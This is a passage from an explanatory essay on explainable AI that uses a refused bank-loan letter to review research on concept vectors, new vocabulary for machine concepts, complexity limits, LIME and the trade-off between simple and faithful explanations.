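| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.20 | +0.70 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.01 |

The score rises for four of the five applicants, so the result is 80%. This does not mean that 80% of refusals happen because money runs out before payday. The result ignores how much each score changes, so applicant E, for whom the concept hardly matters, counts as much as applicant C. It also describes the group as a whole, and for applicant D the effect runs the other way. If most of the loan officer's examples happened to be students, the vector may point partly towards being a student. It would be sensible to repeat the exercise with two random groups of accounts, because if they also produced about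 80%, the figure would not be evidence about paydays.

The vector found for a concept can depend heavily on the examples used to fit it. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) fitted vectors for the same 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network, using two collections of labelled photographs. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for each concept, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, was below 0.1, and for "rock" it was slightly negative. Yet most of the vectors were good at telling photographs that contained the concept from those that didn't. In a network with hundreds of activations, many different boundaries can separate the two groups, so both vectors may be right, but an analyst who has found one can't claim that it is the network's only representation of a rock.

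Other methods had the same weakness. One, which labels individual units in the network, gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on which of two photograph collections it used. For example, it labeled one unit "pool-table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second.

A network can also contain a concept without using it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, uses themes that chess players have names for. They fitted a vector for each theme, then pushed the program's activations in that direction while it solved puzzles on the theme. AlphaZero chose the right move more often, and the vectors that fitted best brought the largest improvement. This is stronger evidence that the program uses a concept than a good fit alone. For simple concepts, such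 as which pieces were on the board, ten labelled positions were often almost as good as the full set.

### Whether people can use the concepts

Readers may fail to recognise a concept even when it is in the network and has a familiar name. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this on 125 people recruited online, most with little knowledge of machine learning. Participants looked at ten photographs and ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts each one contained. The interface calculated a score for each of four scene types from these ticks, and the researchers checked whether the highest score matched the network's answer.

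People recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in a photograph when the list had 8 concepts and 56.8% when it had 32, while the median time per photograph rose from 17 to 46 seconds. The highest score matched the network's answer about 64% of the time in all three conditions. A separate group saw only example photographs for each type of scene and did almost as well, at 60%, in under 12 seconds.

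Perfect recognition would have produced 100% rather than 64%, because the researchers had chosen photographs for which correct ticks would always lead to the network's answer. Even though the words were ordinary ones for visible things, people disagreed with the official labels about what was in a photograph often enough to make more than a third of the predictions wrong.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts, partly because of the fall in recognition and partly because 82% of participants preferred an explanation with 8, 16 or 32 concepts when they could see how accurate explanations of each length were. Some models need far more concepts than that. Barbiero and colleagues examined Steerling-8B, a language model built around about 33,000 labelled concepts, and found that about 500 of them accounted for nearly all of the measured influence on its next word. When they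 cut the number to 16, its predictions became worse.

It is also unclear whether networks build their answers from the concepts in these explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the concepts were usually harder for a computer to learn than the categories they were supposed to explain. In one explanation, the concepts for "bathroom" were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and each was harder to learn than "bathroom". The network may well have recognised the room without first identifying these objects.

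Some engineers would avoid the vagueness of everyday words by writing a system's rules in formal logic, where every symbol has an exact definition. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can read rules written in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions that must hold over time, such as "stay at least two squares from every opponent until you reach the flag". The 62 participants, some already familiar with formal methods, judged whether sets of such conditions would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a simple capture-the-flag game.

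They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They also leaned towards approval, which made them more accurate on specifications that worked and less accurate on those that didn't. This is a problem for explanations because a reader who wrongly approves a faulty rule gives the writer no reason to change it, whereas a confused reader may ask for help.

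### Checking that both sides mean the same thing

Barbiero and colleagues use the term "concept alignment" for the requirement that a model's scores follow the user's meaning. This is easiest to check on pairs of cases. The model has to put any two cases in the same order as the user would, but the size of the difference between them doesn't have to match, just as two people can agree which of two apples is heavier when one weighs them in grams and the other in ounces.

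The loan letter can be used to test the condition. The applicant owes 850 on a card with a limit of 1,000, which is 85%. Someone else owes 10,000 on a card with a limit of 20,000, which is 50%. If asked which of the two "relies heavily on credit cards", most people would probably name the second, but the model takes 18 points from the first and none from the second. That phrase therefore fails on this pair, while "the share of your card limit in use" passes. Ranking the two people correctly doesn't show where "too much" begins, so the letter still has to give the 55% figure.

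Barbiero and colleagues applied the condition to three models that process both images and text, using the word "red". They coloured a picture of a handwritten digit in steadily stronger shades of red and compared the models' rankings with the true order. All three made many errors. Two of them, Moondream2 and Qwen2, sometimes gave a different answer when the two pictures swapped places.

The researchers then repaired Moondream2, which had made the most errors, without retraining it. They sorted example pictures by redness, matched each test picture to the nearest example in the model's internal representation, and ranked the test pictures by the position of their matches. The ranking was now perfect. The model's internal representation evidently captured the shades correctly, and the information got lost somewhere between its image processing and its verbal answer. This is a good reason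 not to judge whether a model understands a word by asking it.

It is better to ask about the same concept in many different ways. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (Corrêa de Araújo, de Almeida Maia and Pedrini, 2025) tested three older vision-language models this way. The models were good at recognising and counting objects but unreliable at locating them, and some gave conflicting answers when a question was reworded.

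Redness is an unusually convenient concept because we can measure the true order of things by how red they are. To order applicants by how "financially stretched" they are, the bank would have to ask people to compare pairs of applicants, and those people might disagree. Applicants and loan officers would probably produce different orders, and the letter should then follow the applicants' order.

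### Whether AI needs new words

This approach assumes that the user already has a suitable word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that users often don't. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even concepts they seem to share will differ on inspection. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model that roughly tracked whether text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give it a new name, as a reminder that what it tracks probably isn't what people mean by sentiment. They want researchers to coin words for machine concepts and teach those words to people.

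Their main evidence that people can learn such concepts is the AlphaZero study. Schut and colleagues searched the program's calculations for ideas that another program could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four grandmasters then each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

The grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%, or by five, three, two and one puzzles out of the 12 or 16 at each stage. No comparison group of grandmasters studied other positions, so practice or an easier second set could explain some of the improvement. Schut and colleagues did include such a comparison when they taught a computer program, and the chosen positions worked better than random ones. One grandmaster failed to learn an idea about valuing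 space over material, finding AlphaZero's move beforehand but missing it in the later test.

The experiment supports the claim that experts can learn a machine's ideas, but it didn't teach the grandmasters any new words. They learned from positions and lines of play, and they used ordinary chess terms to comment on the ideas. One explained that a bishop move was clever because it provoked a pawn advance that left a weakness to attack later. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim discuss the obvious objection to their argument, which is that people can always describe an unfamiliar concept by combining words they already have, even if the description is long. The grandmasters' comments fit that objection.

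They largely concede the point. They say that any concept may well be describable in existing words, but that the description would be cumbersome. Someone who had to describe a house every time would struggle to talk about houses at all, and would never come up with compounds like "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a reasonable defence of new words, but it is weaker than the claim in their title. The remaining disagreement is about convenience, which depends on how often the reader will need the concept.

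A result from Barbiero and colleagues gives the stronger claim some support. They trained a small language model that could predict text only through 623 concepts. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a second route that bypassed the concepts closed most of the gap. So the 623 concepts left out something the model needed to predict well, though a longer list of ordinary concepts might have covered part of it.

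*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) later compared new words with long descriptions directly. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. For each of seven behaviours, including short answers, flattery, wrong answers and frequent use of the word "like", the researchers added one new word to Gemma, a small Google model. They adjusted only that word's numbers until using the word in a request produced the behaviour shown in 2,100 training examples. They then asked the model what each new word meant and had a stronger model condense its replies into a plain-English instruction.

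On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The plain-English instructions closed 83%, and the best single-word synonyms closed 39%. The new words' whole lead over the instructions came from the "like" behaviour, where the new word closed 103% of the gap and the instruction closed 32%. Over the other six behaviours, the instructions averaged 92% and the new words 90%.

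The test that seems to favour longer descriptions was an easy one, because the researchers had produced their training examples with English requests such as "short answer", so existing words were bound to cover most of the behaviours. They also included a less familiar concept, an answer to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability. For that concept, the new word succeeded 67% of the time, against 28% for a prompt with five examples, but they did not try a long description. The model could write its descriptions only because the researchers had first taught it the new words, which suggests that a coined word can be useful to researchers even if the public never sees it.

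Asked for synonyms for the new word for single-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question cut Gemma's responses from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and a Gemini model's from a median of 37 sentences to 4. To both models, "lack" apparently means something like "brief". The word is short and common enough to pass a readability formula, but an explanation that used it in this sense would mislead human readers.

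These experiments measured what models do with new words, not what people would do with them. Gilpin and colleagues' definition requires a vocabulary that is meaningful to the user, but not one the user already knew. A loan officer who reads thirty explanations a day could learn a term such as "payday gap" in a week and be glad of it. The applicant reads only one letter, so a new term would take her extra time to read and she may never see it again. The argument from "house" and "houseboat" therefore hardly applies to her.

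If the bank's network relied on a spending pattern with no everyday name, the letter would have to describe it in a sentence or two, perhaps with an example from her own statements. The grandmasters learned from examples, and in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, example photographs did nearly as well as named concepts. The Court of Justice has held that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it, so a bank that can't describe the pattern in terms an applicant would recognise may have to use a model without it.

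## Measuring and limiting complexity

An explanation in familiar words can still be too much to take in, like the letter that listed four hundred features in everyday English. Before the bank can limit complexity, it has to decide what to count. Researchers have counted features, rules, conditions per rule, ideas the reader has to learn, and steps needed to work out an answer. For decision trees, they have also measured depth, which is the most questions anyone must answer to reach a result.

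These counts can rank the same explanations differently. Here are four from the worked example:

| Explanation | Features | New ideas | Work for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table of points | 5 | Score, pass mark | Five sums and a comparison |
| The if-then rule | 3 | None | Three checks |
| "You lose 0.6 points for each percentage point of card use above 55%." | 1 | Points | A subtraction and a multiplication |
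| "With your card use at 55% of the limit, we would have approved the loan." | 1 | None | None |

The last two are equally complex if the bank counts only features, but one of them requires arithmetic in a unit the applicant has never seen.

An experiment by Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, shows that a decision aid's layout can matter even when the features are identical. They asked 186 people, nearly all without military experience, to play soldiers at a checkpoint and classify approaching vehicles. All participants used the same three facts: whether the vehicle had several occupants, whether it slowed down, and whether there were other signs of a threat. One group had a short decision tree that let them stop as soon as one fact determined the answer. A second group had a full tree that always went through all three facts, and a third had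 a table of all eight combinations. The three aids gave the same answer for every vehicle.

People made mistakes 10.1% of the time with the short tree, 12.6% with the full tree and 13.1% with the table. In a surprise memory test, 93.5% of the short-tree group reproduced their aid perfectly, compared with 79.0% of the full-tree group and 48.4% of the table group. The paper's abstract describes all these effects as large, but the difference in mistakes was small to medium in the paper's own tests. Participants also practised with their aid dozens of times, while the applicant will probably read her letter once or twice.

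### How a size penalty enters training

Programs that learn rules from data usually favour small models, though not mainly for the reader's sake. As Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, explain, a program could otherwise write one very specific rule for each past case. It would get every past case right and learn nothing useful about the next one. Developers prevent this by making the program minimise a combined score:

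errors + λ × size

The number λ sets the price of complexity. Suppose the bank's program has found three decision sets and tested them on 1,000 past applicants, with size measured as the total number of conditions:

| Decision set | Errors | Conditions | Score if λ = 0.1 | Score if λ = 2 | Score if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 120 | 3 | 120.3 | 126 | **150** |
| Medium | 90 | 8 | 90.8 | **106** | 170 |
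| Large | 80 | 30 | **83** | 140 | 380 |

The program picks the set with the lowest score, so it chooses the large set when the penalty per condition, λ, is low and the small set when it is high. At λ = 2, an extra condition is worth including only if it prevents more than two errors. Developers can also penalise other properties of a rule set. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a decision-set method by Lakkaraju and colleagues that takes account of the number of rules, the number of conditions, and how much the rules overlap.

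Another approach, minimum description length, needs no λ. The program looks for the model with the shortest total description, counting both the text needed to write down the model and the text needed to write down everything it leaves unexplained. But a compressed description may be a poor explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite Munroe's example of driving directions that say to take every left turn except onto prime-numbered highways and streets named after presidents. These could be the shortest directions available, but no driver would want to use them.

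The formula has no term for the reader. A developer who chooses λ to get the best predictions on new applicants may therefore end up with a model whose size is wrong for the letter.

### Computing an answer and following one

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measure something more abstract, the amount of computation needed to answer a question about a decision. They consider three questions, which in the loan case would be:

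- What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the refusal?
- What is the smallest set of facts that would guarantee a refusal, whatever the other facts were?
- If some facts stay fixed, how many of the possible applicants would get the loan?

The set of facts in the second question is called a sufficient reason. Suppose that account age and income can together add at most 12 points. Card use of 85% leaves the applicant with 42 points, so she could still have reached 54 with no other penalties. With three recent applications as well, she could reach at most 33 + 12 = 45. The model also took points off for late payments, but the first two facts are enough to guarantee a refusal.

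Barceló and colleagues proved the following results for models whose inputs are all yes-or-no facts. "Easy" means that the computation needed grows at a manageable rate as the model gets bigger, and "hard" means that, under standard assumptions, no method can guarantee this.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
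| Counting approvals | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Neural networks are never the easiest to explain, which fits their reputation. Whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. The researchers don't present their notion of interpretability as definitive. Their results describe what happens as models grow very large, but the loan model has only five inputs. If each were a yes-or-no fact, there would be only 32 possible applicants, and a computer could check them all almost instantly for any type of model. The notion also has little to do with the effort of reading a letter, since the bank's computer does the searching and the applicant sees only the result.

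A computer can check almost instantly whether one particular change would reverse a decision, but this was among the slowest tasks when researchers timed people on it.

### Timing the reader

Many arguments for a limit start from George Miller's 1956 claim that people can hold about seven items in working memory. But an item can be large. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "CIAFBINSA", which is easier to remember when divided into CIA, FBI and NSA. The limit of seven also doesn't translate directly into lines of a letter, because the applicant can look back at what she has read.

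Lage and colleagues directly measured how much harder different kinds of complexity make explanations to use. They wrote decision sets by hand to look like the output of a machine-learning system. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each question concerned a different alien, and an on-screen dictionary listed the foods or drugs in each category.

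Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they used the rules to choose a recommendation. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules. In the counterfactual task, they saw one change to the alien's circumstances and said whether it would alter the answer. The researchers recorded how long correct answers took, how often participants were right, and how hard they found each explanation on a scale from 1 to 5.

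Six experiments tested three kinds of complexity, each once with meals and once with medicines. One pair varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each recommendation (2 or 5). Another pair varied the number of cognitive chunks (1, 3 or 5), which are newly defined ideas that a reader has to hold in mind as a unit. The rules either named each chunk or repeated its definition wherever it applied. The last pair varied how often the same input appeared, from two to five times.

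The team recruited 900 people online, 150 for each experiment, and kept 367. It excluded people who failed the practice questions and six who took more than five minutes on a single question. The results therefore describe people who could already do the tasks reasonably well.

| Change to the explanation | Effect on time, meals | Effect on time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
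| One more term in each recommendation | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Leaving concepts unnamed inside the rules | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of an input | +0.9 (not significant) | +1.9 (not significant) |

The paper's text and its table of results don't match on the effect of length. According to the text, extra lines and terms had a statistically significant effect only for meals. In the table, the evidence is stronger for medicines, with a p-value for lines of about 0.00001. The p-value for meals is 0.003, which would not survive the team's correction for multiple tests. Other results, including the ratings of named concepts, show the same reversal, so somebody may have swapped the labels in either the text or the tables. The coefficients are almost the same for meals and medicines, so the mismatch matters little to someone deciding how long a letter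 should be.

Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, or 6 seconds per concept. Going from two lines to ten added only 8 to 9 seconds, or about 1 second per line. The design exaggerated this difference, because participants needed every new concept to reach the answer but could skip any line that didn't apply to their alien. Nearly every line of the loan letter is about the applicant, so an extra line there may well take her more than a second.

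None of these variations significantly changed accuracy. That isn't strong evidence that complexity is harmless, because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. In pilot studies, accuracy dropped sharply when people had to hurry. An applicant with no instructions and no payment might stop reading instead of spending another 24 seconds, and would then misunderstand the explanation.

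People got significantly more counterfactual questions wrong than simulation questions, and in most of the experiments they took about 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them. The bank should therefore work out the counterfactual and print it, rather than expect the applicant to derive it from a rule.

Difficulty ratings mostly followed response times, rising by about 0.05 points for each extra line and about 0.2 for each new concept. Lage and colleagues warn that online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so the ratings may partly reflect pay.

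*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, used only the verification task and kept 452 of 600 recruits. Each line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, and each new concept added 4.6 to 8.4. At those rates, eight more lines would add 26 to 30 seconds and four more concepts 18 to 34, so the large gap between them disappears. Each repeated term also added about two seconds, and accuracy fell slightly as explanations got longer. Both studies support avoiding unnecessary concepts and lines, but they don't establish a fixed ratio between their effects.

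They agree more closely on named concepts. The researchers expected a name to save time, as a defined term does in a contract, but people were faster when the definition stayed inside the rule. Lage and colleagues suggest that readers may have to consult two lines instead of one when a concept is named. Each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, so a name might still be worthwhile in a document that, unlike the loan letter, used it twenty times.

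### The case against equating short with clear

Fürnkranz and colleagues question the assumption that smaller models are more interpretable. They distinguish comprehensibility, which is how few mistakes people make when applying a model to new cases, from plausibility, which is how readily people accept it. Even if shorter rules are easier to apply, people may find longer ones more convincing.

Researchers tested plausibility with 158 pairs of rules on four topics. Each pair had a short rule and a long one that covered a similar number of cases. In one pair about mushrooms, the short rule had a single condition, a smell of anise, and the long rule had four, about the gills, stalk, ring and spores. Online workers gave 1,002 judgments about which rule in a pair was more plausible.

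They didn't prefer the shorter rules on any subject. For mushrooms and the quality of life in cities, they tended to prefer the longer ones, with rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.20 between length and plausibility (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For traffic accidents and films, the correlation was close to zero. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it is based on only ten pairs of rules.

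Part of the preference for longer rules came from misreading the word "and". In everyday English, inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party means inviting both groups, not just the people who belong to both. Someone who reads a rule that way will think that each extra condition makes it cover more cases, when it covers fewer. In a second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues added screening questions about the logical meaning of "and", and the share of people failing the entry quiz rose from 11–13% to 31–44%. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and shrank to 0.28 for mushrooms.

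This is a problem for the bank's if-then rule, which joins three conditions with "and". A reader could easily mistake them for three separate grounds for refusal. It would be safer to leave the rule out of the letter than to explain its logic to applicants.

Readers' prior knowledge also seems to matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models of different sizes. The students rated the larger models as easier to understand when the subject was employment, which the researchers expected them to know about. They preferred the smaller models when the subject was contact lenses, which was unfamiliar. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. They preferred a display that showed how much every factor counted for or against the diagnosis, much as the child-welfare screeners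 did.

These are opinions, and a person can find an explanation convincing without being able to use it. In studies that measured performance, people tended to do better with smaller models. Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people mostly answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently as models grew. Piltaver and colleagues later found a similar relationship for decision trees. But people don't always do better with shorter explanations. Lage and colleagues cite a small qualitative study by Kulesza and colleagues in which more complete explanations helped people form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked.

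Psychologists have had a similar argument about everyday explanations. Tania Lombrozo found in 2007 that people favour simple ones, at least in laboratory tasks. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, a study of medical symptom checkers, describes an older experiment about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. People preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one that gave a separate cause for each symptom. The pregnancy explanation is simple because one cause accounts for all three symptoms. The bank can't give the applicant an explanation of that kind, because no single fact accounts for all her lost points.

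Zemla and colleagues found in 2017 that people may favour complex explanations instead. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* offers a way to reconcile the two results. People may want an explanation about as complex as the event, and the events in Zemla and colleagues' study were more complicated than Lombrozo's laboratory examples. In *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, people preferred an explanation that named several factors that together were enough to produce the effect over one that named only the factor that differed between two cases.

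A refused applicant probably suspects that more than one thing counted against her. If so, a letter that mentions only her card may look evasive, even though its counterfactual is correct. She would probably be more satisfied with three reasons, but none of these preference studies can show whether she would understand the decision better.

### Length in chatbot answers

Two studies from 2026 looked at how people react to explanations from language models, which can be of any length. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini about money and health. They treated it as a sign of trouble when users repeated or rephrased an earlier request, or said they didn't understand the answer.

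Longer answers did not consistently come with more signs of trouble. In short answers, a more varied vocabulary came with fewer repeated requests, but this advantage faded as answers grew longer. Wang and colleagues propose a "complexity budget", in which an answer that is demanding in one respect has less room to be demanding in another. The idea is sensible, but the signs they used miss anyone who misunderstood an answer and was satisfied with it, because that person has no reason to ask again.

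Length was more clearly associated with difficulty in tutoring. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that each additional 100 words in a tutor's reply went with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. If 60% of students would otherwise have shown understanding, 20% lower odds would reduce that to about 55%. The tutor may have written more when a problem was hard or a student was already lost, so the extra words may not have caused the confusion.

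In the same data, concrete elaboration was associated with greater understanding even after the analysis controlled for length. Extra length may therefore be worthwhile when it comes from an example rather than from general commentary.

Both studies infer understanding from what people typed next instead of testing it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Friedman and colleagues that came closer to a test. It varied the length of a language model's explanations and checked whether people noticed faulty reasoning. Medium-length explanations worked better than shorter or longer ones, which suggests that an explanation can be too short to check or too long to follow, but the best length may differ between tasks.

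### A limit for the loan letter

A complexity limit taken from a published study may not apply to other tasks. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) treats eight concepts or fewer as the best range for human accuracy, citing the photograph study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In that study, the shorter list helped people recognise the concepts but not predict the network's answer. Ticking off objects in photographs also has little in common with reading about a refused loan.

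The bank would do better to start from its specification, which lists the questions the applicant should be able to answer after reading the letter. A reasonable first draft would give three reasons and one counterfactual without introducing any newly named concepts, then list the other data and explain how to request corrections and reviews.

The bank could then test this draft against a shorter version with one reason and a longer one that explains all five inputs in full. It should keep an addition if more readers answer the specification's questions correctly, or if more of them find a mistake planted in the data. This works like the penalty in training, except that each item must improve readers' answers enough to justify its inclusion, rather than the model's predictions. The bank would have to check separately how much accuracy the shorter versions lose.

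The limit is too tight if readers think card use was the only factor, or miss a late payment recorded in error because the letter doesn't mention it. Repeated phone calls asking what else the bank considered are another sign. If the limit is too loose, readers may name income as a reason for the refusal when it actually helped their application, take longer without getting more answers right, or stop before they reach the instructions for requesting a review.

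Readers may show both sets of signs at once. If a different model based a refusal on thirty small penalties, giving three reasons would leave out most of the explanation, and giving thirty would be too many to follow. The bank would have to group related penalties under headings that applicants recognise, or use a model with fewer penalties.

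## Keeping a simplified explanation accurate

A letter can meet every limit on length and complexity and still be false. The letter that falsely blamed the applicant's low income is simpler than the true one by every count in the previous section, so a bank that chose on simplicity alone would pick it. The true explanation of this refusal involves several facts, whereas an invented reason can be as simple as its author likes.

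### Why readers' ratings can favour persuasion

Asking readers to choose may not solve this. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the reader's knowledge, preferences or expectations. Even shortening a list to make it easier to follow counts as persuasive, so the word doesn't imply dishonesty.

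People find a model easier to understand and trust when it matches what they already expect. If their expectations are wrong, they can rate an explanation higher because it contains the same mistake. An applicant who assumes that banks turn people down for low incomes might well prefer the false letter. Herman expects the problem to grow as researchers publish the methods that score best with users and others copy them. Herman's position paper includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

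Gilpin and colleagues restate Herman's warning as a bias towards simpler descriptions, but Herman's argument also implies that ratings could favour a longer, less accurate explanation if it matches what the reader already believes. This broader argument fits the evidence on rule length better, because people did not consistently prefer short rules.

Gilpin and colleagues also call it "fundamentally unethical" to simplify a description in order to increase trust if users cannot understand the description's limitations. They consider it worse still to design the explanation to hide undesirable features of the system. By this standard, a bank may still send an applicant a short letter that gives the three main reasons for its decision, so that she can act on them, and tells her that two other facts helped her slightly. It may not leave out postcodes to avoid complaints if its model uses them.

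Herman's main remedy is for the designer to first write the most accurate description possible in terms the reader knows, and only then simplify it. For example, a program might build a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut it to 10 levels. Anyone can then compare the two trees to see what was lost.

Herman also suggests writing the reader's expectations into the formula that selects the explanation, by adding this penalty:

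C × Σ (result the reader expects − result the explanation gives)²

The sum runs over a set of cases, and C, between 0 and 1, represents how much people trust their own judgment over the explanation. The penalty would still pull the explanation towards the reader's beliefs, but the designer could see and adjust the strength of that pull. Herman acknowledges that finding out what readers expect takes a lot of resources, and that any trait missing from the formula would continue to bias the result.

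Gilpin and colleagues would judge an explanation method across the full range from most interpretable to most complete. A method that does best with two reasons may do badly with ten, so people who test at only one length could choose the wrong method. They also want systems to offer more detailed descriptions, even if these are harder to read. Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou (2020), in *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)*, found that the trade-off between interpretability and completeness was one of four main debates in the 64 papers they reviewed.

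### How accurate is a shortened list?

To draw the curve, we need to measure accuracy at each length. Suppose the bank ranks the five contributions to the applicant's score by size, ignoring plus and minus signs, and keeps only the largest. All five sizes add up to 18 + 9 + 8 + 5 + 2 = 42.

| Items kept | Share of the 42 points covered | Score if a reader adds them to 60 | Distance from the true score of 32 |
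|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 42 | 10 |
| 2 | 64% | 33 | 1 |
| 3 | 83% | 25 | 7 |
| 4 | 95% | 30 | 2 |
| 5 | 100% | 32 | 0 |

Every extra item makes the list more accurate if accuracy means the share covered, but if it means closeness to the true score, the two-item list is more accurate than the three-item or four-item list. The two-item list leaves out −8, +5 and +2, which almost cancel. The third item adds the −8 but still leaves out the 7 points that offset most of it. Checking only whether each list leads to the right verdict wouldn't show which is more accurate, because all five totals fall below the pass mark of 50.

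The better measure depends on what the reader will do with the list. Someone estimating the score could do it well with two items. But the applicant needs to check the facts that counted against her, and a two-item list would omit the late payments, so coverage is the better measure for her letter.

The size of a contribution also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Her card use lowers her score by 18 points compared with someone at 55% of the limit. Compared with someone at 70%, it lowers her score by 9, no more than her recent applications do. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) raises the same problem with salaries. If a loan model accepts only applications with a valid salary, software cannot test the effect of salary by removing it. It has to substitute another salary, and it is unclear which one to use.

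### How LIME makes the trade

For a neural network, the bank could estimate the contributions with LIME, the local approximation from the first section, which balances accuracy against simplicity in a single formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case x as follows:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

- **x** is the case to explain, such as the applicant, and **ξ(x)** is the resulting explanation.
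- **f** is the original model.
- **G** is a family of simple models, such as linear ones, and **g** is one member of it.
- **πₓ** gives more weight to altered copies of the case that are closer to the original.
- **L** is the error g makes when it imitates f on those copies.
- **Ω(g)** is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features g uses.

The formula resembles the size penalty used in training, but here the bank's model stays the same and only the explanation shrinks. For linear explanations, the error is

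L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy and z′ is the same copy in readable form, such as a list of the words present in a text. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.

This example considers only card use. Near 85%, a straight line that subtracts 0.6 points per percentage point of card use matches the bank's model exactly. One altered copy of the applicant has 80% card use and a weight of 0.9, and another has 40% card use and a weight of 0.1. The model scores them 35 and 50, while the line predicts 35 and 59. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 9² = 8.1. If both copies had a weight of 1, it would be 81.

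The line is wrong at 40% because card use below 55% carries no penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues call accuracy around one case *local fidelity*, and warn that it doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. For someone already at 40%, a local explanation based on small changes would show that card use makes no difference, even though card use decided the first applicant's case.

In their experiments on text, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for explanations of up to K words and to infinity for longer ones. They kept K constant and left the choice of other values to later work, so someone still has to decide how much a reader can handle. Length and error are both measurable, so an analyst can run LIME with K = 1, 2, 3 and so on and plot the curve that Gilpin and colleagues ask for.

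Even the best simplified explanation, g, may not match the model well. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of image patches can explain this, because the tone covers the whole picture. They suggest estimating how faithful each explanation is and showing the estimate to the user.

### Nothing but the truth, or the whole truth

A shortened letter can be wrong in what it includes or in what it leaves out. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested these two problems separately in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*. They call an explanation sound if it tells "nothing but the truth" and complete if it tells "the whole truth". Gilpin and colleagues use "completeness" in a sense that includes accuracy, so "coverage" is a clearer name for the second property. The false income letter is unsound, while a letter with three true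 reasons is sound but has limited coverage.

The researchers built a music recommender that chose artists from the tastes of similar listeners, then chose songs using 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a computer science background each received up to eight recommendations with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had picked it.

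The researchers used four versions of the explanations. To reduce soundness, they described a simpler model trained to imitate the real one, either a single tree or a rule with one feature. To reduce coverage, they left out information, such as some of the similar listeners or an overview of the process. They scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones.

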